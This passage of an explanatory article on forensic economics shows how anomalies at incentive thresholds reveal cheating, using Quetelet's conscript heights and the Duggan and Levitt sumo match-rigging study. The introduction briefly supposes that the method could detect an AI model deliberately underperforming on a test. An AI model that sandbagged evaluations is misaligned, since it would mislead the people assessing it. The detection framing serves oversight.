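# Detecting hidden cheating and deliberate underperformance where incentives jump

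## How an incentive jump can reveal hidden behavior

Forensic economics uses economic reasoning and statistics to find hidden behavior. Because its practitioners rarely have a confession or a witness, they work from records of results (exam scores, match results, sales figures) and some knowledge of who stood to gain from which result. One branch of the field studies incentive jumps, which economists call discontinuities or nonlinearities. These are points where a small change in a result brings a large change in reward, such as the pass mark on an exam. If people cheat to get past an incentive jump, an unusually large number of results fall on the profitable side. Economists have used this idea to study sumo wrestlers, schoolteachers and basketball teams, and the same reasoning applies to an AI model that might deliberately do badly on a test.

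In economists' terms, a principal is someone who relies on another person, the agent, to do a job, as an employer relies on a salesperson or a school district relies on a teacher. Hidden cheating and underperformance are hard to detect because the principal often sees only the outcome, which depends partly on luck. A salesperson who sells 41 units in a bad quarter may have been unlucky or may have made little effort, and the sales figure alone can't show which. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, a study of match rigging in Japanese sumo, make the same point about corruption in general. People who engage in it try to leave no trail, so most of the evidence was anecdotal, and researchers have to look for indirect signs.

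*Forensic Economics* (Zitzewitz, 2012) surveys a literature that runs from teachers who cheat on exams to road builders who skimp on materials. A summary of the survey on Dartmouth's page *Eric Zitzewitz* describes three strategies for detecting such behavior. One compares two sources that ought to agree. Ski resorts reported more snow than government weather stations did, and the difference grew at weekends, particularly at resorts within driving distance of a big city. Another tests the reasons people give for what they do. Personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend mutual funds that advertised with them, even after accounting for the funds' past returns and expenses. The third uses discontinuities in incentives. Compliance with a Securities and Exchange Commission regulation fell when a chairwoman who opposed the rule replaced a chairman who favored it. The incentive in that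 example changed on a particular date. When an incentive instead jumps at a particular outcome, such as a score or number of wins, the investigator can also predict exactly where on the scale of outcomes the anomaly should appear.

### Quetelet's conscripts

Duggan and Levitt date the first empirical study of corruption to 1846 and credit it to Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian astronomer and statistician. (Hankins (1908), in *Adolphe Quetelet as Statistician*, finds the argument in an article from 1845.) Quetelet had height measurements of French conscripts. The army exempted men shorter than 1.57 m, so a centimeter or two could decide whether a man had to serve. Quetelet believed that heights follow the bell-shaped curve now called the normal distribution, and he calculated how many men should fall into each height group. The data fit well except near the 1.57 m cutoff, where there were too many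 men below it and too few between it and 1.597 m.

Francis Galton's *Hereditary Genius* (1869) reprints the figures for 100,000 conscripts, in inches. The minimum of 1.57 m is 61.8 inches. The last column below is calculated by subtraction, and the last row adds up four of the original groups.

| Height (inches) | Men measured | Men calculated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 61.8 | 28,620 | 26,345 | +2,275 |
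| 61.8 to 62.9 | 11,580 | 13,182 | −1,602 |
| 62.9 to 63.9 | 13,990 | 14,502 | −512 |
| 63.9 to 65.0 | 14,410 | 13,982 | +428 |
| 65.0 to 66.1 | 11,410 | 11,803 | −393 |
| Above 66.1 | 19,990 | 20,084 | −94 |

The two height groups just above the minimum have a total of 2,114 fewer men than expected, and the group below it has 2,275 more than expected. According to Hankins, Quetelet estimated that about 2,000 men had escaped service by reducing their height by two or three centimeters.

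It matters that the shortage and the surplus nearly match. Both columns add up to roughly 100,000, so a shortage in one group has to reappear as a surplus somewhere. Most of that surplus is in the one group that the army sent home. If men just over the minimum had instead hidden from the recruiters and never turned up, the surplus would be spread over all the other heights.

It is less clear how the men came to be recorded as too short. Galton reports that Quetelet blamed fraudulent returns, which points to whoever filled in the forms. Utah State University's *Adolphe Quetelet (1796-1874)* suggests that the men bent their knees. Both explanations would produce the same counts, so the counts can't show which is right. The table also groups together everyone under 61.8 inches, so it can't show whether the surplus lies just below the cutoff, where fraud would put it, or among much shorter men.

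### The four steps, on a small example

Quetelet's reasoning generalizes into four steps.

1. Find the place where the reward jumps.
2. Predict the outcomes that would occur if nobody deviated.
3. Measure the gap between actual and predicted outcomes on each side of the jump.
4. Rule out the other causes that could produce the same gap.

A hypothetical company has a branch of 100 salespeople and pays $2,000 to each one who makes at least 50 sales in a quarter. Someone with 49 sales gets no bonus, and someone with 60 gets the same bonus as someone with 50, so the incentive jump lies between 49 and 50 sales. The company knows from the years before the bonus how sales are usually distributed. It also has a second branch of 100 people who sell the same products without a bonus.

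| Sales in the quarter | Expected without a bonus | Branch with the bonus | Branch without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| 45 to 49 | 20 | 9 | 21 |
| 50 to 54 | 20 | 31 | 19 |
| 55 and over | 30 | 29 | 31 |

The "expected" column is the counterfactual distribution, the pattern of outcomes that would appear if nobody deviated. The company based its counterfactual on its own history, and Quetelet based his on a mathematical curve. Duggan and Levitt use probability to calculate how many wins wrestlers would collect if all were identical and each bout were independent. Any error in the counterfactual carries through to every later step of the analysis.

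Excess mass is the share of outcomes just past the jump beyond what the counterfactual predicts. Here it is 31% minus 20%, or 11 percentage points. The matching shortfall on the other side, 20% minus 9%, is the missing mass, and it is also 11 points. The simplest reading is that eleven people who would have finished slightly short finished slightly over. A good season for the whole industry would look different. Everyone's sales would rise, more people would reach 55, and there would be no hole at 45 to 49. (Economists who studied exam grading in New York later turned this subtraction into a formal estimate.)

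Luck alone also moves people between rows, and the standard error measures by how much. It is the typical distance between a count and its expected value when nothing but chance is at work. For *n* people who each have probability *p* of landing in a given row, and whose results don't depend on one another, it is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)).

With 100 people and a probability of 0.2, the standard error is √16, or 4. The bonus branch's row has 31 people where 20 are expected, so the count is 2.75 standard errors too high. A count of 31 or more would occur by chance about six times in a thousand. The formula fails if people's results are correlated, for instance if one large customer places orders with half the branch in the same week.

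If Quetelet's table rests on 100,000 separate men, the same formula gives a standard error of about 139 for the group below the minimum. The surplus of 2,275 is then about sixteen standard errors, too large to attribute to luck. Sir John Herschel made the general point in an 1850 review of Quetelet's work, reprinted as *On the Theory of Probabilities*. He wrote that enough trials take the total result "almost out of the domain of chance" and expose any cause common to the whole series, even one that tilts the odds only slightly. A wrong curve would therefore show up just as reliably as fraud.

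The curve was also somewhat wrong. The group between 63.9 and 65.0 inches has 428 more men than the curve predicts, about four standard errors. Fraud at the minimum height is a poor explanation for this surplus, because a man in that group would have had to lose more than two inches to escape service. Galton presented the table as a case of "most striking agreement" between theory and measurement, but Hankins objected that a misfit to the normal curve may equally well show that the assumptions behind the curve don't hold. In *Was Quetelet's Average Man Normal?*, Gallagher (2020) ran eight tests of normality on another of Quetelet's famous data sets, the chest measurements of Scottish soldiers. Six gave strong evidence that the measurements were not normally distributed.

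Quetelet's conclusion about the conscripts is probably still right. The gaps between the curve and the recorded counts on the two sides of the minimum height are roughly four and five times as large as the gap at 64 inches, and they are in the direction that would keep men out of the army. But "some 2,000" is only a rough estimate of the size of the fraud, because the curve could be off by 400 men at the minimum, as it was at 64 inches, where there was no reason to cheat.

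A placebo group guards against this sort of error. It consists of cases that resemble the suspected ones but lack the incentive or the means to cheat, so the anomaly should not appear. The company's second branch has no bonus, and its sales show no gap at 50. This rules out explanations unrelated to the bonus, such as the product shipping in boxes of ten. Honest hard work could still explain the gap at the first branch, because staff without a bonus also have no special reason to work harder to get from 49 to 50.

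To test for hard work, the company needs a third branch where the bonus is the same but nobody can fake a sale, perhaps because head office counts sales from customers' payments. Suppose 26 people there land between 50 and 54. Honest work would then account for about six of the eleven extra people in the first branch. The other five would be unexplained, although with counts this small they could be due to luck. Duggan and Levitt have a similar comparison group in sumo, made up of wrestlers whom two former insiders named as honest. These wrestlers stood to gain from an extra win like everyone else.

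### Four sources of an anomaly

A gap at an incentive jump can come from chance, from honest effort, from sorting or from deliberate deviation.

Chance is the easiest explanation to handle, provided that the investigator fixes the location of the jump before looking at the data. The probability of a surplus this large arising by chance at any one threshold is six in a thousand, but someone who searched a hundred unrelated thresholds would have nearly even odds of finding at least one.

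Honest effort can produce the same pattern as cheating. A salesperson with 48 sales on the last Friday of the quarter might make ten more phone calls and close two more deals. The customers are real, but the resulting table is identical to the one a cheat would produce. Similarly, wrestlers who need one more win for a winning record win far more often than expected. Duggan and Levitt call that, taken alone, "far from conclusive proof" of rigging, since a wrestler with more at stake may fight harder.

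Quetelet didn't have to separate cheating from honest effort, because effort can't make a man shorter and his true height doesn't depend on what the army requires. If recorded heights respond to the army's minimum, the response must come from how the men were measured or how their heights were written down. Few later cases are this clear, because sales, exam scores and wins all depend partly on how hard people try.

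Sorting changes who ends up near the line without changing what anyone does there. Suppose salespeople who can see by mid-quarter that they will miss the bonus tend to quit, and the company deletes leavers from its records. The row from 45 to 49 empties out, even though nobody sold more or invented a customer. Sorting usually leaves missing mass without a matching pile next to it, but some kinds leave a pile too. If the organizers of a tournament gave weaker opponents to wrestlers who needed one more win, those wrestlers would win more often without cheating or trying harder. The remedy is to compare the same people against the same opposition, with and without the incentive.

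Deliberate deviation is behavior that someone chooses because of the incentive and against the rules or the principal's wishes. The salesperson invents a customer, or talks a friend into ordering in March and cancelling in April. The second trick leaves another trace, because April cancellations will rise among people who finished with 50 to 54 sales and hardly at all among those who finished with 60. Extra phone calls would not produce that pattern, so it is much better evidence than the original pile. Duggan and Levitt look for a similar after-effect in later bouts between the same two wrestlers.

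### What "deliberate" means when only outcomes are visible

Outcome data such as heights or sales don't record intentions, so "deliberate" here means that the outcome responds to the incentive while ability and the task stay the same. Suppose a group of salespeople keeps the same customers and products. If a gap appears in their results at 50 when the company introduces the bonus, moves to 60 when the company moves the target to 60, and disappears when the bonus ends, then the salespeople are producing it because of the bonus. Bad luck and incompetence can't explain this pattern because neither depends on where the company sets the target.

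Most of the effort goes into holding ability constant. Duggan and Levitt do this by comparing bouts between the same two wrestlers. Quetelet could only compare his conscripts' heights with the curve he expected them to follow. Height tables from years with a different minimum height would have made a stronger test, because a gap caused by fraud should move with the minimum, while one caused by some peculiarity of French bodies should not.

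The definition also covers honest effort, because effort responds to incentives too. Showing deliberate deviation therefore requires both a response to the incentive and evidence that somebody broke a rule or acted against the principal's wishes. That evidence has to come from a placebo group that lacked the means to cheat, from a second trace like the April cancellations, or from the nature of the thing measured, as with height.

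The definition also covers people who aim for a worse result. The conscripts wanted a lower measurement, and the same four steps apply to a team that gains by losing or a test-taker who gains by failing. The definition does not identify which individuals cheated. If Quetelet's surplus was all fraud, about one in thirteen of the 28,620 men recorded below the minimum had cheated, and the rest really were that short.

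## Sumo wrestlers who need one more win

Professional sumo holds six tournaments a year, each lasting 15 days, and wrestlers in the top divisions fight one bout a day. A wrestler who wins at least eight of his 15 bouts is certain to rise in the official ranking, and one who wins seven or fewer falls. How a wrestler lives depends largely on his rank. Duggan and Levitt put the yearly income of wrestlers ranked fifth to tenth at about $250,000 and that of the seventieth-ranked wrestler at about $15,000. Wrestlers below the top 66 also do chores for the others in their stable, the house where they live and train.

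### What the eighth win is worth

An extra win usually moves a wrestler up about three places. The eighth moves him up about 11, because it turns a demotion into a promotion. At Duggan and Levitt's rough figure of $3,000 a year per place, the eighth win is worth about $33,000 a year and an ordinary win about $9,000.

This difference creates room for a deal. Suppose a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses meets an opponent with eight wins and six losses on the last day, and each would have an even chance of winning an honest bout. Fixing the bout raises the first wrestler's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, which is worth half of $33,000, or $16,500. The opponent gives up a 50% chance of an ordinary win, which is worth $4,500. Any payment to the opponent between those two amounts leaves both men better off if they aren't caught.

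Hori and Iwamoto, in *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, state the condition more generally. Let *S* be what a wrestler has at stake in the bout (his gain from winning plus his loss from losing), *q* his own estimate of his chance in an honest bout, *F* the expected cost of an injury in an honest bout and *P* the expected punishment for cheating. In this simplified notation, wrestler *i* can buy a win from wrestler *j* at price *B* if

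*q*ⱼ*S*ⱼ − *F*ⱼ + *P*ⱼ < *B* < [(1 − *q*ᵢ)*S*ᵢ + *F*ᵢ − *P*ᵢ] / (1 + *c*ᵢ),

where *c* covers the cost of raising the money or paying a go-between. The left side is the least that the seller will accept and the right side is the most that the buyer will pay. Fear of injury widens the gap between them, because a fixed bout is safer for both men. Fear of punishment narrows it.

No court would enforce such a bargain, so each man has to trust the other to keep it.

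### Too many eights

Duggan and Levitt collected data on almost every official bout in the top divisions from January 1989 to January 2000, more than 32,000 bouts among 281 wrestlers. Each bout appears twice, once for each wrestler, for a total of over 64,000 observations. The data include who fought, who won, the day of the tournament and, for about 98% of the sample, the wrestlers' stables. Duggan and Levitt dropped less than 5% of the observations because of missing data, coding errors or withdrawals due to injury.

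Their counterfactual distribution is the binomial, which treats every bout as a coin toss. The probability of exactly eight wins in 15 is then 6,435/32,768, or 19.6%, and the probability of exactly seven is the same. But 26.0% of wrestlers finished with eight wins, an excess mass of 6.4 percentage points, and 12.2% finished with seven, a missing mass of 7.4 points. The distortion is much smaller at nine wins (16.2% of wrestlers) and six (13.9%), where coin tosses would give 15.3% each. Some wrestlers who bought a win on day 13 or 14 may have then won another bout and finished with one more win than they needed.

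The paper gives the sample size for these percentages as "60,000 wrestler-tournament observations", which can't be right, because 67 tournaments with nearly 70 wrestlers each produce fewer than 4,700. Dividing 64,000 wrestler-matches by 15 gives about 4,270, and not everyone completed all 15 bouts, so the true figure is roughly 4,000. The 60,000 is probably the number of wrestler-matches (4,000 × 15).

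The slip affects the standard error. With 4,000 wrestlers and a probability of 0.196, the standard error is √(4,000 × 0.196 × 0.804), or about 25 wrestlers. This is 0.63 of a percentage point, almost four times what a sample of 60,000 would give. The surplus at eight wins is about 256 wrestlers, or ten standard errors, and the shortfall at seven is nearly twelve standard errors, so chance did not produce the pattern. Results within a tournament aren't fully independent, since one man's win is another's loss, but this hardly matters when the gaps are so large.

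Differences in ability don't explain why fewer than half as many wrestlers finish with seven wins as with eight. Because some wrestlers are better than others, we would expect more of them at the extremes and slightly fewer in the middle than if all were equally skilled. But every bout has one winner and one loser, so the distribution should still be close to symmetrical around seven and a half wins, with nearly equal shares at seven and eight.

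### Comparing the same two men

A histogram can't show whether the men who reached eight wins had easier opponents at the end. To deal with this, Duggan and Levitt predicted the result of each bout with a regression:

Win*ᵢⱼₜd* = *β* Bubble*ᵢⱼₜd* + *γ* Rankdiff*ᵢⱼₜ* + *λᵢⱼ* + *δᵢₜ* + *εᵢⱼₜd*

- **Win** is 1 if wrestler *i* beats wrestler *j* on day *d* of tournament *t*, and 0 if he loses.
- **Bubble** is 1 if only wrestler *i* is on the margin for an eighth win, −1 if only his opponent is, and 0 if both or neither are. Each of the last five days has its own Bubble variable and its own *β*.
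- **Rankdiff** is the gap between the two men's official ranks before the tournament.
- ***λ*** and ***δ*** are fixed effects, constants that absorb lasting differences between wrestlers or pairs of wrestlers. (The subscripts on *δ* suggest a constant for each wrestler in each tournament, but the published tables list only constants for wrestlers, opponents and pairs.)
- ***ε*** is everything else, including luck.

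A match is on the margin when one wrestler can still either reach or miss his eighth win. On day 15 he must have exactly seven wins, on day 14 six or seven, on day 13 five, six or seven, and so on. Since Win is either 0 or 1, *β* is a change in the probability of winning. A *β* of 0.25 means a wrestler on the margin wins 25 percentage points more often than he otherwise would.

| Day | Excess win rate, no controls (points) | Excess win rate, same two wrestlers compared (points) | Standard error of the second figure |
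|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 2.0 |
| 13 | 9.6 | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| 14 | 15.0 | 16.8 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 24.4 | 26.0 | 2.2 |

The third column includes a constant for every pair, so it compares how a wrestler did on the margin with how he did in other bouts against the same opponent. The excess grows slightly in this column, whereas it would shrink if the organizers had been giving weak opponents to men who needed a win. Lasting differences in strength between opponents therefore don't explain the excess. Using match records from a public website for the same years, Hori and Iwamoto got almost the same results, including 25.0 points on day 15 and 1.2 on day 11.

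Match rigging and honest effort could both explain the rise toward the last day, so the trend across days can't distinguish between them. A wrestler with five wins on day 13 needs three more, so buying one may be a waste of money, whereas a wrestler with seven wins on day 15 knows that one more will give him the eight he needs. For the same reason, an honest wrestler is more willing to risk injury on day 15 than on day 13.

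### Where "half" comes from

From the day-15 figure Duggan and Levitt conclude that, if rigging accounts for all the excess wins, half of the last-day matches on the margin are crooked. The reasoning takes two lines. Let *r* be the share of these bouts that the two men have fixed. The wrestler on the margin wins all of those, and he wins half of the honest remainder. He wins about 75% overall, so

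*r* + (1 − *r*)/2 = 0.75, and therefore *r* = 0.5.

In general *r* is twice the excess win rate. The paper's estimates for the earlier days are about 28% on day 14, 22% on day 13 and 10% on day 12.

The 50% estimate assumes that a man on the margin wins half of his honest bouts. If he wins them with probability *p* instead, because he tries harder or his opponent, already safe with eight wins, eases off a little, then the rigged share is *r* = (0.75 − *p*)/(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.6 the share falls from 50% to 37.5%, at 0.65 it is about 29%, and at 0.75 it is zero. The win rates alone are compatible with any of these values. One half is close to the maximum, unless pressure makes honest wrestlers perform worse on the margin than they usually do. It is also an average over a group of bouts, not the probability that a particular bout was rigged.

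### The next time they meet

An opponent who throws a match will want something in return, and a win at a later meeting is one convenient option. About 74% of pairs who met with one man on the margin met again within a year. Duggan and Levitt therefore followed each pair through its later bouts, separating cases where the man on the margin had won from those where he had lost. The figures below show his win rate in other meetings with the same opponent, in percentage points relative to their much earlier meetings.

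| Meeting | Margin wrestler had won | Margin wrestler had lost |
|---|---|---|
| One or two meetings before | +1.9 | −3.5 |
| First meeting after | −7.9 | −4.0 |
| Second meeting after | +2.8 | −3.9 |
| Third meeting after, or later | +2.2 | −1.3 |

A wrestler who won on the margin did about 10 points worse at the next meeting with the same opponent than he had just before, and then recovered completely. A wrestler who lost on the margin showed almost no change. This is what we would expect if the winners were returning a favor, since a wrestler whose opponent refused to lose would have no favor to return.

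Honest effort does not easily explain this pattern. A man who won by trying unusually hard, or by luck, should return to his normal win rate next time, not drop below it for exactly one bout. Revenge by the beaten opponent also fits poorly, because it should appear when both men are on the margin too, where the loser has lost far more, and in those cases the winner did no worse at the next meeting. Wrestlers don't generally take turns winning either. When Duggan and Levitt added a pair's past results to the regression, a previous win was associated with a slightly higher chance of winning again.

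Other economists have since reproduced the result. Kashaev, Plávala and Aguiar (2024), in *Entangled vs. Separable Choice*, used a public archive with 64,304 observations for the same years and found a drop of 9.4 points after a win on the margin (standard error 1.8) and a rise of 0.4 after a loss (standard error 2.5). If the two estimates are roughly independent, they differ by about three standard errors. Hori and Iwamoto left out the highest-ranked wrestlers, looked only at pairs who met again in the next tournament, and found drops of 14.5 points after a win and 1.0 after a loss. These are largely the same bouts, so the agreement shows that the calculation is sound but adds little independent evidence about wrestlers.

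The table does not rule out one innocent explanation, which is that the opponent might have needed an eighth win of his own at the second meeting and fought harder for it. Kashaev and colleagues checked this with a simpler comparison, without the linear regression, on records from 1983 to 2019. They took 344 pairs of wrestlers, A and B, in which each man had at some time been on the margin against the other, and kept only later meetings in which neither man was on the margin in the last three days. A won 47.0% of the later meetings when he had been the one on the margin, and 55.7% when B had. A gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. When they kept only later meetings from the first ten days of a tournament, the gap was in the same direction, but the evidence was weaker (*p* = 0.08).

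The reversal is the best evidence of deals in the results themselves. It appears in the bouts where a deal would produce it, and it is missing from the two kinds of bout where the wrestlers made no deal or had no reason to make one.

### The wrestlers whom insiders named

Two former wrestlers publicly named 29 men who, they alleged, rigged matches and 14 who refused to. The 43 make up only 15% of the wrestlers in the data, but they were prominent men with long careers, and more than 60% of the observations involve at least one of them. Duggan and Levitt estimated the excess win rate on the margin for every combination of the two lists, in percentage points:

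| Opponent | Man on the margin named corrupt | Man on the margin not named | Man on the margin named clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named corrupt | 26.0 | 27.0 | −1.0 |
| Not named | 27.1 | 18.1 | 4.1 |
| Named clean | 3.6 | −3.3 | 2.2 |

The five figures that involve a clean wrestler are all statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the other four are all large. The clean wrestlers serve as the placebo group. If honest effort were worth 25 points, they should have had those points too. Weighting the three estimates in the last column by their precision gives about 2 points for honest effort, with a standard error of about 2.3 if the three are independent. Even an effect of 7 points would only lower the rigged share on day 15 from 50% to about 42%. (The estimates don't separate day 15 from earlier days, and effort may count for more on the last one.)

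The first column is even stronger evidence. Corrupt wrestlers did 26 points better on the margin against other corrupt wrestlers but hardly any better against clean ones, who would not take a deal. A wrestler who tries harder when he needs a win would do so against any opponent.

The lists of names come from accounts published in 2000, at the end of the period that the data cover, so the insiders may have called a man corrupt partly because they had noticed that he never lost when it mattered. If so, the table is partly circular. This would easily explain the top left corner. It explains the bottom left corner less well, unless the insiders had also noticed which opponents beat desperate men and put those opponents on the clean list. That is possible, but the insiders said they knew the trade firsthand, and the simpler reading is that they knew who took part.

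Duggan and Levitt say that most of the unnamed wrestlers appear to be corrupt as well. That conclusion depends on how deals happen. If a deal needs two willing men, and willing men among the unnamed behave like those on the corrupt list, then an excess of 18.1 points against 26.0 implies that both men were willing in about 70% of bouts between unnamed wrestlers. With random pairing, about 83% of the men in those bouts would be willing. These estimates depend heavily on the two assumptions about willing men, and they don't show which unnamed wrestlers were corrupt.

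Hori and Iwamoto provide a comparison that doesn't rely on testimony. Wrestlers in training, who rank below the top divisions, fight only seven bouts per tournament, and their fourth win has the special value that the eighth has in the top divisions. Between 1989 and 2000, a trainee on the margin in his last bout did 0.3 points worse than expected, with a standard error of 3.9. Trainees' win totals follow the binomial distribution almost perfectly. They can gain rank by winning, but they have little money to buy a win, and they rarely meet the same opponent in the next tournament, so they can't easily offer to lose a later bout in return.

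The trainees are an imperfect placebo group. A win brings them less money, so they have less reason to try hard as well as to cheat. The organizers also usually pair trainees with equal records, and when two men with three wins each meet in the last bout, both are on the margin and neither has a spare win to sell. The estimate therefore rests on the unusual bouts in which only one man was on the margin. Even so, it makes it unlikely that wrestlers in general win 25 percentage points more often when a winning record is at stake.

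### Journalists, prizes and stables

In the remaining tests, Duggan and Levitt looked at what makes a wrestler on the margin more or less likely to win. They dropped 1989, the first year of data, and pooled the last three days of each tournament, when a wrestler on the margin ordinarily wins about 12 to 16 percentage points more often than expected.

Press coverage of match rigging peaked twice in the period. In the spring of 1996, two former wrestlers made allegations, and both died a few weeks later in the same hospital, hours apart. Police found no evidence of foul play. In late 1999 and early 2000, another former wrestler, Keisuke Itai, made further allegations, which newspapers abroad reported. In the three tournaments closest to these episodes, the advantage of wrestlers on the margin fell by 15 to 19 percentage points, depending on the controls, which eliminated it. The eighth win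 was worth as much in those tournaments as in any others, so an honest wrestler had just as much reason to try.

This is good evidence, but three tournaments aren't many. The standard error of the drop is 7 to 8 points, and in the version that compares the same two men, the drop is not significant at the 5% level. Duggan and Levitt also had to judge which tournaments the press had affected. The result is also consistent with a milder explanation than bribery, in which men who are safe with eight wins normally coast against a desperate opponent but stop when reporters are watching. The next-meeting results are evidence against this explanation, because a wrestler who merely coasted has no claim to a return favor.

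The advantage also nearly vanished when the opponent was in the running for a prize. The tournament champion gets $100,000, and there are $20,000 awards for fighting spirit and technique. Duggan and Levitt counted a man as a contender if he had one of the five best records so far, since about half of such men go on to win a prize. Against a contender, the wrestler on the margin lost 13 to 16 points of his advantage. A contender has good reason not to sell a match, but he also has good reason to fight as hard as he can, and if both men make a special effort, the efforts should roughly cancel. The prize test therefore can't distinguish match-selling from extra effort.

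The stable test gives stronger evidence of match rigging. Wrestlers from the same stable never fight each other, but wrestlers from any two stables meet repeatedly. For each pair of stables, Duggan and Levitt calculated how often the wrestler on the margin had won in all the other bouts between them, whichever stable he came from. Where that rate was 10 percentage points higher, the wrestler on the margin was about 3 percentage points more likely to win the current bout, and the estimate is nearly five standard errors from zero. Differences in effort would tend to have the opposite effect. A stable full of fierce competitors should win more often when its own wrestlers are on the margin and lose less often when its opponents are, so its successes and its opponents' successes would offset each other.

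Duggan and Levitt infer from this that stables coordinate the rigging, but the evidence that deals exist is stronger than the evidence about who makes them. The same correlation would appear if willing wrestlers happened to cluster in certain stables and made deals on their own. Adding a constant for each pair of wrestlers can't separate these explanations, because wrestlers don't change stables and the constant would absorb the entire stable effect.

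The published estimates do not support two predictions from the theory of repeated games. Deals without contracts are easier to sustain when the parties expect to meet often, because anyone who breaks the deal has more to lose. So pairs who meet frequently should rig more matches, and men about to retire should find fewer partners. The estimate for frequent meetings has the wrong sign and is smaller than its standard error. The estimate for the last year of a career has the right sign, at 2 to 4 points, but its standard error is 4 to 5 points. The paper's introduction still mentions the decline in the last year as evidence. Duggan and Levitt had also claimed, in the abstract of their 2000 working paper, that winning on the margin was more frequent between men who had met often, but the published table doesn't support this.

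One related estimate did reach significance. A wrestler with five years in the top ranks was about 4 points more likely to win on the margin than a newcomer. Duggan and Levitt read this as the value of a reputation for keeping one's word, but a veteran may simply have steadier nerves. The repeated-game account could still hold if the whole sumo world punishes a wrestler who breaks a deal, because it then wouldn't matter how often two particular wrestlers met. Hori and Iwamoto assume something like this in their model. This is plausible, but the account would then fit either result, so the observed result doesn't support it.

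### The missing part of the payment

Duggan and Levitt estimate that wrestlers return about two-thirds of the excess wins at the next meeting. The figure seems to come from comparing the 10-point drop among winners with the 15-point advantage on the margin. But the drop is an average over bouts that the wrestler on the margin won, while the advantage also includes bouts he lost. Measured over the same bouts, the paper's own estimates are a drop of 6 to 7 points and an advantage of 15 to 16, so the share returned is a little under half. In Hori and Iwamoto's version, the drop is 9.6 points and the advantage is 18.3, so the share is just over half.

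By any of these figures, the opponent gets back less than he gave up. In Duggan and Levitt's earlier manuscript, most pairs who met with one man on the margin did so only once, so the return favor was usually an ordinary win, worth about as much as the one the opponent had given up. He would need a full win back just to break even, and he also took a risk. If rigging explains all the excess wins, opponents must have had some further reason to lose.

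Sumo wrestlers were rumored to buy wins with cash, but the match results contain no trace of it. In Hori and Iwamoto's model, a buyer can combine cash with a promised loss. He pays a reduced price and promises to lose to the seller in the next tournament, and if they don't meet there, he pays the rest of the full price in cash. The model also implies that the leading wrestlers would mostly pay cash, because they have it at hand and would give up more by promising to lose, since they expect to beat most opponents. Lower-ranked wrestlers would give up less by trading wins. This mix of cash and trades would produce a partial reversal like the one in the data.

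Part of the shortfall could also be honest effort, which creates no obligation to lose later. A third to a half of the excess wins have no matching loss at the next meeting, and we can't tell from the results how many of those a wrestler bought and how many he earned. Duggan and Levitt write that increased effort "cannot explain the findings". This is true of effort alone, because effort wouldn't make the winner lose more often at just the next meeting, or depend on whether the opponent is on an insider's list. The records of the clean wrestlers and the trainees suggest that effort accounts for only a small share of the excess wins. But an investigator who wanted to know how much money changed hands would need other evidence, such as the text messages that Japanese police found on wrestlers' phones in a later investigation.

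## What later sumo data and the 2011 scandal showed

In the summer of 2010, Japanese police seized wrestlers' phones while investigating illegal betting on baseball. According to Sumo Fan Magazine's *Yaocho timeline* (*yaocho* means match fixing), the phones held text messages in which wrestlers asked opponents to fix bouts and explained how they would lose and at what price. The messages became public in February 2011, and Hori and Iwamoto call them the first clear proof that wrestlers rigged bouts. The Japan Sumo Association had always denied match fixing. As recently as November 2010, a court had upheld an order that a publisher pay damages over a magazine report on match rigging.

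The police were looking for gamblers, but the Taipei Times (2011) reported that there was no evidence so far of any bets on the rigged bouts. This is consistent with Duggan and Levitt's theory that wrestlers rigged bouts for the sake of rank.

The messages can't directly confirm the original estimates, which cover bouts up to January 2000, a decade before the police seized the phones. But researchers can use them to test the method. If excess wins on the margin are a sign of rigging, they should appear in the years just before the scandal, mostly among the wrestlers who took part.

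### The sanctions

The association cancelled its spring tournament, and a special committee named 23 people as match riggers on April 1, 2011. It advised 19 wrestlers to retire and one stablemaster to leave. Three others received two-year bans. *Yaocho update* (Gould, 2011) reports that these three had confessed, and that the association also demoted or suspended 17 stablemasters connected with the wrestlers. *SUMO BOUT FIXING*, a compilation of press reports by Facts and Details, puts the number effectively expelled at 25, which may include people the association punished later.

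Gould writes that the association lacked concrete proof against several of the 23, and he doubts that so many second-division wrestlers had rigged bouts while hardly anyone in the top division had. Some of those punished went to court. The association called match rigging "an entirely new problem which did not exist in the past whatsoever". Because the text messages are recent, only older evidence, such as past match results, can refute that claim.

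### Fewer excess wins after 2000

Hori and Iwamoto collected data on about 390,000 bouts among 3,379 wrestlers, from November 1988 to July 2012. After reproducing the original pattern, they repeated the analysis for two later periods, one before the scandal and one after. They left out the four highest ranks because these wrestlers expect to win ten or more bouts and rarely need to worry about reaching eight. The table shows the excess win rate for wrestlers on the margin in percentage points, with standard errors in parentheses.

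| Day | Jan 1989 to Jan 2000 | Mar 2000 to Jan 2011 | May 2011 to Jul 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.7 (2.9) | 4.6 (2.4) | −0.1 (6.7) |
| 12 | 10.7 (2.2) | 3.8 (2.1) | 7.3 (5.6) |
| 13 | 14.5 (1.9) | 6.6 (1.9) | 3.4 (5.2) |
| 14 | 16.9 (1.8) | 6.8 (1.9) | −0.7 (5.8) |
| 15 | 27.2 (2.3) | 10.9 (2.5) | 6.8 (7.4) |
| 13 to 15 together | 18.3 (1.1) | 7.7 (1.2) | 3.2 (3.4) |

From day 12 onward, the excess wins after 2000 are less than half of what they were before. For the last three days of the tournament, the excess fell from 18.3 points before 2000 to 7.7 after. That drop is more than six standard errors, so it isn't luck. If rigging explains all the excess wins, wrestlers rigged about 54% of day-15 bouts on the margin before 2000 and about 22% after.

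The excess was largest in the 1990s, which makes the association's claim hard to believe. If match rigging had been new in 2011, the excess should have been small in the 1990s and grown later.

### Cash or a return favor

The reversal at the next meeting, the other important sign of rigging in the 1990s, almost disappears after 2000. From March 2000 to January 2011, a wrestler did 3.0 points worse in the next tournament after winning on the margin (standard error 2.6) and 3.2 points worse after losing (standard error 2.8). These similar drops are not evidence of deals, because a deal would lead to a drop only after a win, though Hori and Iwamoto read them as a weaker form of the old pattern.

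So the test that gave the best evidence for the 1990s finds nothing in a period when some wrestlers were certainly rigging bouts. One possible reason is that they had started to pay in cash. Hori and Iwamoto's model shows when wrestlers would prefer to trade wins instead. Let *D* be the discount on the cash price that the buyer gets for promising to lose next time. With the same symbols as in the condition for buying a win, and primes for values in the next tournament, both men prefer a trade if

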